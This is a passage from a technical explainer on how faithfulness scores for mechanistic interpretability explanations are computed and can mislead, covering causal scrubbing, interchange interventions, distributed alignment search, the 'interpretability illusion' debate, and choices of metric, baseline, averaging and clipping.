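In every row, the score for all three together is within about two points of the product of the separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured score was 35%. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it shows how a few moderately accurate claims can result in a poor overall score. If it did hold, ten claims that each scored 95% would score 60% together.

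These tests were less demanding than the full algorithm. They used one alternative text per example instead of a fresh draw for each path, and nearly all the claims they tested were about which routes carry important information, not what that information means. The 35% is strong evidence that the standard account omits important routes in this model, but it does not show that the routes in the account are wrong. The researchers asked some of the people who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right.

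### Why specific hypotheses tend to score lower

Chan and colleagues distinguish making a hypothesis more accurate from making it more specific. Correcting the label on heads 1.0 and 2.0 made the parenthesis hypothesis more accurate, and the score rose from 88% to 93%. Adding an account of where those heads get their information made it more specific, and the score fell back to 88%.

The score falls because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. Suppose a researcher treats the whole three-number network as one node that computes the OR. Causal scrubbing can then swap only whole inputs with the same answer, so everything inside the network stays consistent. Splitting the node into A, B and D allows A and B to run on different inputs, so any interaction between them that the researcher missed can cause errors.

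The proof of the maximum-entropy result also yields a formula for how much more random the mixture becomes. If an input contains H bits of information, the one-node version has an entropy of H. Leaving aside the unimportant inputs, the version with A, B and D has an entropy of

2H − I(A; B)

where I(A; B) is the information that A's and B's interpreted values share. If H is 10 and the two values are independent, splitting the node doubles the entropy from 10 bits to 20.

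The vaguest hypothesis Chan and colleagues tested was that the parenthesis network's output represents whether the string is balanced, with no claim about how the network works that out. The only swaps were between whole strings with the same label, so the loss did not change and the score was 100%. The 72% for all three claims is more informative than this 100%, because that hypothesis could have scored much lower.

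For the same reason, two explanations with equal scores may not be equally good. The version of claim 1 with the wrong label scored 88%. The corrected version with claim 2 added is more accurate and more detailed, but it also scored 88%. Comparing scores is more useful when both hypotheses cover the same parts at the same level of detail, or when the more specific one also scores higher.

Even that second case can mislead, because extra swaps sometimes raise the score. In the first version of claim 3, which scored 77%, head 2.1 received the whole residual stream at each position from a single string. When Chan and colleagues split the stream into two parts and drew them from different strings, the score rose to 81%, and with four parts it rose to 84%. They concluded that separate draws had diluted the signals that were setting off head 2.1 by mistake. They rejected the higher scores because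 a hypothesis that allows the parts to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same one. They propose letting an adversary require that the parts be drawn together, which would bring the score back to 77%.

Chan and colleagues prefer specific explanations, other things being equal, but had no settled way to reward them. One idea was to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the mixture. A vague hypothesis would come close to that limit because it forbids most swaps.

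### What the score supports

Causal scrubbing comes closer than the usual circuit score to testing whether a reduced model is faithful, because a wrong description of a component leads to wrong swaps, which can raise the loss.

But the test checks only which inputs a component treats alike. Labelling A "the first number is 3 or less" would produce the same swaps as "the first number exceeds 3". The test is good at finding distinctions that the network makes and the hypothesis ignores, but a label can be too detailed and still pass. If the researcher claimed that A represents the first number's exact value, the test would swap A's activation only between inputs with the same first number. The hypothesis would then pass even if A represents only whether that number exceeds 3.

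The final score is also a less strict test than the swaps behind it. It compares the average loss of the scrubbed network with that of the intact one, so it has the same form as a recovery score. As with CMD, opposite changes on different inputs can cancel out and leave a perfect score. Chan and colleagues chose the average because matching the whole pattern of outputs would require explaining the network's noise, and even explaining a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to explain why a network performs well, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the explanation would behave like the network on a particular input.

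One commenter on *Causal scrubbing* liked the method but worried that it "sets the bar too high" for something to count as a real circuit. The parenthesis results partly support this worry. Forty independent draws can make a small error in one label look like a serious failure, and an account that captured much of how the network works scored only 72%. Even Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse circuits fell short of this standard.

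The authors partly agreed that their standard was inconsistent. They allow a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same interpreted value, yet they accept hypotheses that don't fully preserve performance. The exact-match rule can even make the test too easy. If a component represents a continuous quantity, there may be no other input with the same value, which leaves nothing to swap. They had tried a version in which the hypothesis makes some swaps more likely than others, but had not resolved its conceptual problems.

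Reviewing the work later, co-author Buck Shlegeris thought that researchers had little incentive to use causal scrubbing because it makes their explanations look bad, and that it does so "because they actually are unimpressive". On this view, the test is as strict as it should be, and no one has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples. Another commenter reported that an explanation of a toy network for modular arithmetic held up quite well under causal scrubbing, so a good explanation can pass.

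That is a fair defence of the swaps, since a complete account of a network should hold under all of them, but it is a less convincing defence of the percentage. One of the authors later admitted being confused about what the numbers mean. A score of 72% could come from a mostly correct account with one sensitive label or from an account with several serious gaps.

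## Interchange interventions: testing what the explanation predicts under change

In causal scrubbing, researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable and check that the network still performs well. In an interchange intervention, they swap activations that should change the output, use the explanation to predict the new output, and check whether the network produces it.

The test belongs to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to neural networks, where the network is the complicated model and an algorithm with a few variables is the simple one. The researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable its own group of neurons and leaves out the rest. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if setting its variables always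 has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how often the two agree.

The researcher doesn't have to say how the neurons encode a value. If an input gives a variable the value 9, the activations of that variable's neurons on that input count as an encoding of 9.

### An example: adding three numbers

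Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher proposes that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that a certain group of neurons holds S.

The researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input. Putting the 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the source input, saves the activations of the chosen neurons, and writes them over the same neurons during the base run. The network should now output 12. This prediction is demanding because 12 is not the right answer to either input.

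Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = tests with matching outputs / all tests

This is the simplest version of Asiaee's fidelity F. The table shows the IIA that three networks would have if each number were equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9.

| What the chosen neurons hold | Output after the swap | IIA |
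|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 100% |
| x only | 9 | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6.7% |

All three networks add perfectly on ordinary inputs, so only the swap distinguishes them. The neurons that do nothing still score 6.7% because the base and source inputs sometimes have the same x + y, in which case the algorithm predicts no change.

This floor is much higher when there are few possible answers. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For each pair, the algorithm has a variable that records whether the shapes match. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 tests for each variable and 531,441 tests that change both variables using separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and confirmed that the two agreed on every test.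 But if the neurons aligned with one variable did nothing, the tests of that variable would still score 56%, because its value is the same in the base and source inputs five times out of nine.

### How the test differs from causal scrubbing

Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to swap between. It doesn't change any values inside the algorithm, so there is no new output to predict.

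| | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs swapped | Any two | Two that give the variable the same value |
| Expected result | The output changes as the algorithm predicts | Performance survives |
| Change inside the algorithm | The matching swap | None |
| Activations replaced | Those aligned with the chosen variables | Every activation |
| What later components receive | The same swapped activation | A separate copy for each path, possibly from different inputs |
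| Quantity averaged | Agreement on each test | Loss |

In the addition example, causal scrubbing could run the network on (1, 2, 3) but give the chosen neurons the values they take on (0, 3, 8). Because x + y is 3 in both, the output should stay at 6. If the neurons hold only x, the output falls to 5, which reveals the mistake. If they have no effect, the output stays at 6, as the hypothesis predicts. An interchange intervention detects this second mistake directly, while the full scrubbing procedure detects it only because it also scrambles the neurons that really carry x and y.

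However, an interchange intervention provides little information about the rest of the network, which runs normally on the base input. A perfect score for S doesn't show where the network stores z, or whether a backup for S would take over if the main neurons failed. Causal scrubbing is a better test of the claim that an explanation has left out nothing important.

Causal scrubbing is also a stricter test when the network uses one component for several calculations. Suppose the network uses S both to compute the total and to decide whether to carry a digit. An interchange intervention sends both calculations the same activation. In the scrubbing tree, each calculation can receive an activation from a different input with the same value of S, so the network can fail if the two activations differ in some detail that the hypothesis ignores.

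IIA scores each test separately, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out, as they can in an average loss. But it records only the final answer, so it misses changes in the network's confidence.

As with causal scrubbing, a label can be too detailed and still pass. The formal theory is stricter than the score on this point. Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction fails if the same activations would have to stand for two different values. This happens, for example, when a researcher claims that neurons encode a number's exact value but the neurons encode only whether it exceeds 3.

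### The MNIST experiment

An interchange score also depends on how much the researcher swaps at once. Asiaee showed this with a small network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits with more than 98% accuracy. Its second hidden layer has 512 units. Asiaee made reduced versions with fewer units in that layer and treated each as an explanation of the original.

Three of the methods gave usable networks. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least across the training data. Affine replacement merges units using learned weighted sums plus a constant. Random pruning serves as a comparison.

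In each test, Asiaee took two images and swapped each retained unit's activation from the second image into the run on the first with a fixed probability. The same swap went into the original network and the reduced one, and the score was the share of tests in which they named the same digit. These are the results with 256 units kept:

| Reduced network | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
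|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Affine replacement | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random pruning | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The two columns cover the same networks and differ only in the intervention distribution, the rule for drawing the swaps. "This reduced network has a fidelity of 98%" is therefore incomplete without specifying that distribution, and Asiaee recommends reporting scores for both weak and strong interventions.

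One reason for the fall, at least for the pruned networks, may be that the swaps replace a larger share of the reduced network's layer than of the original's. At a probability of 0.5, about 128 units take their values from the second image, which is half of the layer in the reduced network but only a quarter in the original. The original's other 256 units still respond to the first image, so it should give the first digit as its answer more often. The imbalance is greater when fewer units are kept, and the scores are lower too, with random pruning scoring only 0.278 at 64 units. At a probability of 0.1, the swaps affect about 10% of the reduced layer and 5% of the original, which is probably too little to change the answer in most cases. Much of the high score may show only that both networks can recognise the first digit despite a small disturbance.

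The mismatch at 0.5 is a failure of the reduced networks, since the units they lack affect the original's output. But no single image would produce a layer that is half one image and half another, so the failure matters only if the explanation is supposed to cover such states.

Affine replacement's score of 0.984 in the mild test is less impressive when compared with the 0.954 from keeping 256 units at random. Its lead over random pruning hardly changes, from 0.030 in the mild test to 0.038 in the severe one, while its score drops by more than 0.4. Variance-based pruning's lead grows from 0.036 to 0.168. The severe test is therefore much better at separating affine replacement from variance-based pruning, even though both do badly on it.

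The better method also depends on the number of units. With 64 units, affine replacement beat variance-based pruning in both tests, by 0.929 to 0.633 at a probability of 0.1 and by 0.462 to 0.364 at 0.5. A fourth method, which Asiaee calls hard pruning, scored about 0.10 even with 384 units kept and mild swaps, the same as guessing among ten digits. Random pruning scored 0.988 with the same number of units, so the number of units removed cannot explain hard pruning's failure.

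### When the variable is a direction

So far, each variable has had its own neurons. In real networks one neuron often takes part in representing several things, so a variable may correspond instead to a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. To swap a value along a direction, the researcher changes only that part of the activation:

patched = b + (v·a − v·b)v

Here a is the activation on the source input, b is the activation on the base input, and v is a unit vector in the chosen direction.

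Researchers can search for v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of the activation space so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. DAS can find variables that no group of neurons encodes by itself, but it finds the alignment by searching for a high score.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can go wrong. Their toy network copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units, whose activations are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit carries x to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

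Patching along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The patch takes information about the source input from the disconnected unit and changes the output through the dormant unit. The hypothesis that the network stores x in this direction would have an IIA of 100%, although neither unit plays any part in the normal calculation.

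Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The Name Mover Heads avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the output of the S-Inhibition Heads. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the name's position in that block, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders, trying to make the model choose the wrong name.

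| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the block's output. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect. For the residual stream, the researchers defined the disconnected part as the part that the three Name Mover Heads cannot read.

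Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP block, which changes every direction at once, slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP patch had created a new pathway, while the residual stream direction was one the model used. They found an even stronger direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that such directions need not reflect anything the block has learned.

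They concede that the block might instead contain two signals about position that normally cancel out, and that the patch separates them. They consider this unlikely as a general account, because they expect similar directions in almost every MLP block between two communicating components. It would be surprising if all those blocks contained real signals that happened to cancel.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. For example, the toy network can be seen as computing x − x + x, which contains two ways of copying the input. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes the suspect direction look like the real one,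 but they think real networks have more meaningful boundaries because attention heads and MLP blocks do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. Activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so even a genuine representation can have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching 5 into 1 through the connected part of that direction gives an output of only 1.8, so the unit appears to fail.

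This calculation is not a valid criticism of the original test. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but Wu and colleagues patch along the connected part, which is shorter, without rescaling it. With the rescaled vector, the output is 5. But the suspect direction also gives 5 after the same correction, because the network has a single output and only one connected direction. The test cannot distinguish a genuine direction from a suspect one in this network, so the toy example is not evidence for or against the test.

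Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Intervening on the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of answers right on the task. Wu and colleagues treat such a low IIA as a failure to find any relevant structure, and say they routinely get much higher scores, such as about 85% in a study of a larger model. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as the better measure here because several components may carry the same signal. If intervening on one component removes half of the model's preference, that component can matter even if the intervention never changes the answer by itself.

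That is a reasonable defence of studying the direction. The toy network does show that a high IIA can mislead, though the IOI result does not. A second experiment also shows this. Makelov and colleagues patched single directions in the MLP blocks of a larger GPT-2 model to change facts it recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part. A successful swap shows that the researcher can control the output from that place in the network. Showing that the network normally uses the same route takes further evidence, such as finding which components write to the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads write to the residual stream direction.

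### Maps that can fit almost anything

DAS normally allows only rotations because it assumes that networks store information along straight directions. Causal abstraction does not require this assumption, and networks seem to store some information in more complicated forms. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function.

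They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then fits almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

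The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. If every input leaves a unique trace in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the inputs behind any swap and produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map has to encode both the inputs and the rest of the network in detail, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from a limited number of examples.

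Their experiments show that researchers can learn some of these maps in practice. They trained a network with three hidden layers on the shape-matching task, using vectors in place of shapes. When the maps were rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had stopped storing the two comparisons separately. But a flexible map (a reversible neural network) gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The most flexible map scored over 80% even on an untrained network.

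The experiments on the indirect object identification task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one internal variable for the order of the names. The flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the solution. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The score for rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

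This last result is some reason to prefer rotations, and Sutter and colleagues are drawn to that preference but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. If a network stores a variable in a curved or otherwise complicated form, allowing only rotations will miss it, but allowing every map makes a high score meaningless. Sutter and colleagues leave researchers to decide case by case, or to report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map.

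The practical danger is smaller than the theorem might suggest. One of the algorithms for the shape-matching task copies the first object before computing the answer, and its score stayed at about 50% under all the maps Sutter and colleagues tried, although the theorem says that a perfect map should exist. They suspect that their map was not powerful enough. On the IOI task, the flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new names would have revealed the problem.

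The same check would not have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2 small. The direction still shifted the logit difference by nearly half when Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Random weights are a more useful control because they revealed a problem in both studies. If an alignment scores just as well after a researcher randomises the weights it is supposed to explain, the score is not evidence of anything those weights learned.

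## How outputs become a percentage: metrics, baselines and averages

After an intervention, the researcher has two sets of outputs, one from the intact network and one from the altered network. To turn these into a percentage, the researcher must choose a metric, decide which values count as 0% and 100%, and average over the inputs.

### What each metric ignores

Suppose a model can complete an IOI prompt with one of only three tokens: "Mary" (the correct answer), "John" or "the". The table compares three invented circuits with the full network.

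| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 40% | 5% | 55% | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Circuit B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Circuit C | 98% | 1% | 1% | 4.58 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so lower is better. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two whole distributions:

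KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the full network's probability for token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

A different circuit scores best on each metric. Circuit A matches the full network's logit difference exactly, because it halves the probabilities of both names. The rest of the probability has gone to "the", which doesn't affect the logit difference. Circuit C has the lowest loss, lower even than the full network's, because loss compares the output with the right answer, not with the full network's output. Circuit B has the lowest KL divergence, although it gives "Mary" only slightly more probability than "John".

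KL divergence doesn't distinguish changes that help from changes that hurt. Circuits B and C have similar values, but B is much less confident than the full network and C is much more confident. KL divergence also counts every token, so a circuit for choosing between two names scores worse if it fails to predict that a name comes next. Circuit A has perfect fidelity if the claim is only about how the model chooses between the names.

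*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used KL divergence to search for circuits because a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the full network's. The search worked less well with logit difference.

Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so circuits B and C get the same score because both give the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finding, since we often care about whether the model gets the question right. For exploratory work they prefer metrics that are continuous and linear in the logits, which can give partial credit to a component that contributes to an answer without determining it.

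Probability is continuous but not linear in the logit difference. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the logit difference in a corrupted run is −4, which gives the right answer a probability of 1.8%. Restoring a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 11.9%. Restoring one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.2%. The two effects are equal in logits, but the first is more than six times as large in probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* warns that probability can overlook negative components for this kind of reason. The same paper patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts, and a larger share of the effect fell on the last token of the subject when measured by probability than by logit difference.

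*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures a circuit's accuracy against the network's own choices, including its mistakes, instead of the true labels. If the network and the circuit each answer 90% of two-choice questions correctly but make their mistakes on different questions, the circuit scores 90% against the labels but only 80% against the network. Agreement with the network is the better measure of whether the circuit is a faithful model of it, because a faithful model should reproduce the network's errors too.

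Metrics are more likely to agree when the intervention changes very little. In the MNIST experiment, Asiaee scored one reduced network with three measures of discrepancy. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, all the scores were between 0.94 and 0.99, and the differences were too small to detect statistically. At 50%, counting mismatched answers gave a fidelity of 0.674, while KL divergence gave 0.578.

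Changing the metric doesn't necessarily fix a bad test, either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits to see whether the one that scored higher also better preserved the intended behaviour. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all misranked some pairs. For candidate circuits in pretrained models, KL divergence misranked 18% of pairs with resampling, 28% with means and 41% with zeros.

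### Turning KL divergence into a percentage

KL divergence has no fixed maximum, so a percentage needs a baseline. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an AI agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small and scored them with

f = 1 − KL / KL(cut)

where KL(cut) is the divergence after replacing every edge in the network with its value from a corrupted run. An empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. After a short period of extra training on each of seven new behaviours, the agent's circuits scored between 0.892 and 0.995.

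These scores are relative to the empty circuit's divergence, so circuits for two behaviours can have the same score but very different errors. A score of 0.9 means that the circuit's divergence is 0.1 if the empty circuit's divergence is 1, but 0.5 if the empty circuit's divergence is 5.

Small divergences are also hard to compute accurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scored 32,477 edges in GPT-2 small by how much divergence ablating each one caused on the IOI task. With 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the scores were negative or off by more than 10%. These errors hardly mattered for finding a circuit, because they affected unimportant edges and left the top 1,000 unchanged. With one 16-bit format, 81.4% of the scores were wrong, but 96.3% of the top 1,000 edges remained. Another 16-bit format produced far fewer wrong scores but recovered only 84.9% of the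 top 1,000.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, found that KL-based scores became unstable at the other extreme, when the model was almost certain of its answer. Some large values were partly due to the difficulty of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

### Loss recovered and the shuffled-label baseline

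The scores in the parenthesis experiment are percentages of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(intact))

Each L is an average loss. *Causal scrubbing* uses shuffled labels for the baseline because the aim is to explain why the network makes its guesses, and someone with no idea why could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. The percentage can be negative or above 100%, and the method's inventors warn that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction. They describe it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses.

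The shuffled-label baseline is much worse than sensible guessing. With all three claims about the parenthesis checker, the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22 and a score of 72%. These figures imply a baseline loss of about 1.22 / 0.28, or 4.36, which is close to the measured 4.30. In the dataset, 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573. By the same formula, it would score 1 − 0.573 / 4.36, or about 87%, which is 15 points higher than the full explanation. This 87% is calculated from the published losses, not measured in an experiment.

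The baseline is so high because the network is extremely confident. Shuffling the labels leaves 61% of them matching the network's answer, since most strings are unbalanced. The other 39% produce nearly all of the loss of 4.30, so the average loss on a mismatch is about 11, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1 in 50,000 for the shuffled label. Almost any less confident set of guesses would have a lower loss.

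If the constant guess were the zero point instead, the score for the most accurate version of claim 1 would fall from 93% to about 48%, and the score for all three claims combined would fall from 72% to about −113%, even though the network, the explanation and the scrubbed outputs would be the same.

The researchers later acknowledged that their scrubbed network did worse than a constant guess and said they should have included the comparison. They still find the result meaningful because scrubbing preserves the variation in the network's activations, so the network stays very confident even when the mixed activations lead it to a wrong answer. They expect that simply rescaling its outputs, with the rescaling trained to minimize loss, would do much better than a constant guess. A commenter in the same discussion agreed that such a test could be worthwhile but said the researchers shouldn't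 expect anyone else to care about worse-than-constant results without a very thorough justification.

The accuracy figures partly support the researchers. The scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The network therefore kept some information about the strings, and its high loss came largely from overconfidence in its wrong answers. But 82% is only 8 points above that simple rule and 18 points below the intact network, so the explanation looks much less complete than 72% suggests.

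### Same average, different outputs

A score can also stay at 100% while many individual outputs change. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that sums a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in each list is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The average absolute error is 2, and the shuffled-label baseline is 6.

A false hypothesis claims that the last number doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces it with the last number from another list.

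| Replacement | Share of cases | Change in output | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | −2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | +2 | 4 |
| No change | 50% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is still 2 because the improvements cancel out the new errors, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though half of the outputs have moved by 2. If the researcher compared the error on each input before and after the swap, the average absolute change would be 1, and the false hypothesis would fail.

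The exact cancellation depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the same swaps would raise the average loss from 4 to 6. But for lists of three digits followed by the 1 or −1, the shuffled-label baseline would be 55.5, so the false hypothesis would still score about 96%.

In the other example, each input is a pair of bits, and the correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The model always returns the first bit, while the false hypothesis is that only the second bit affects its output. All four pairs are equally common, so the model is wrong half the time. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first. This flips half of the model's outputs, but the model is still wrong half the time.

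*Practical Pitfalls* describes this as 100% recovery, but the model's loss and the shuffled-label baseline are both 0.50, so the score's denominator is zero and the percentage is undefined. The scrubbed loss in the experiment was 0.51 because of sampling noise. This example shows that an average can hide changes in the outputs, but it cannot show that a false hypothesis gets a high score.

Cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly, because scrubbing has more errors to remove by accident. The parenthesis network had almost no errors to remove, so cancellation is less of a concern there. *Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at the loss on each input, and Redwood researchers told its authors they had started doing this.

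### Should an explanation match every output?

*Causal scrubbing* averages the loss so that explanations don't have to account for noise. For example, a network might store two variables in a single neuron, so that each interferes slightly with the other. If an explanation describes the two variables and treats the interference as random, scrubbing replaces the interference with that from a different input. The average loss stays about the same, but the errors fall on different inputs than in the original network. Comparing individual outputs would penalise the explanation for this, even though the explanation may describe everything useful that the neuron does.

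In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one commenter suggested measuring the KL divergence between the original and scrubbed outputs instead of comparing their average losses. Someone defending the average replied that researchers may want to know why a model performs well so that they can predict whether it will perform well on new data, and that random interference has little bearing on this. The commenter answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset might matter a great deal on another. For example, a memorised rule could cause harmless errors during testing and then ruin the model's performance elsewhere.

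The reply about new data is the stronger argument when the purpose is prediction. Someone who believed that the adding program ignores its last number would be wrong by 50 on a list ending in 50, and the average loss on the original data did not reveal this. But the defence of the average is sound for the narrower claim that a mechanism accounts for the level of performance on a particular dataset.

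KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel between inputs, but the average can still be low when a few inputs have very large values.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Even with a fixed metric and baseline, there are two ways to turn logit differences into one score. The researcher can average the circuit's and the network's logit differences and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average:

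ratio of means = E[circuit] / E[full network]

mean of ratios = E[circuit / full network]

Suppose there are three prompts.

| | Full network | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000% |

The ratio of means is 7 / 8.01, or 87%, while the mean of the ratios is 3,383%. On the third prompt, the full network's logit difference is close to zero, so dividing the circuit's modest logit difference by it gives an enormous percentage. The ratio of means avoids this by giving more weight to prompts where the full network's logit difference is large, so it provides little information about how well the circuit matches the network on prompts where that difference is close to zero.

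Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means to get the IOI circuit's 87%. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher, and reported several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Ratios are also misleading when the full network gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. If the network's logit difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores −1,000% on that prompt, even though it gets the answer right.

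Even without the outliers, the middle half of the scores for individual IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it came second. The overall percentage therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each type the researcher includes.

Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread across prompts as well as a good average. Otherwise, the average may look good because prompts where the circuit far overshoots the model cancel out those where it falls far short. They found that the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. This is a serious objection to reading the 87% as agreement between the circuit and the model, but less so if the claim is only that the circuit's heads produce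 most of the average preference for the right name.

### Clipping

Some researchers clip scores that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a circuit recovers 0.5 of the gap on one prompt and 1.5 on another. Without clipping, the average is 1.0, so the circuit looks perfect. With clipping, the 1.5 becomes 1 and the average falls to 0.75. If the researcher instead scores each prompt as 1 minus the distance between its result and 1, both prompts score 0.5 and the average is 0.5.

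| Treatment of overshoot | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in the circuit's favour | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Clipped | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Counts against the circuit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Clipping thus prevents an overshoot on one prompt from offsetting a shortfall on another, but it counts the overshoot as full recovery. It can also raise the average. Recoveries of −0.5 and 1 average 0.25 without clipping and 0.5 with it, because clipping counts the worse-than-baseline result as 0.

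Asiaee clips recovery partly because the simplest statistical guarantees require scores with fixed limits. Asiaee also argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values may come from putting the network in an unnatural state, and so may reveal little about its real mechanism. This argument is reasonable for values like the 10,000% in the example above, although a tiny denominator caused that one. It is weaker for a recovery of 1.5, since circuits that leave out negative components commonly overshoot by a moderate amount. Reporting how many results were clipped at each limit would preserve evidence of such overshoot.

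### Worst-case inputs

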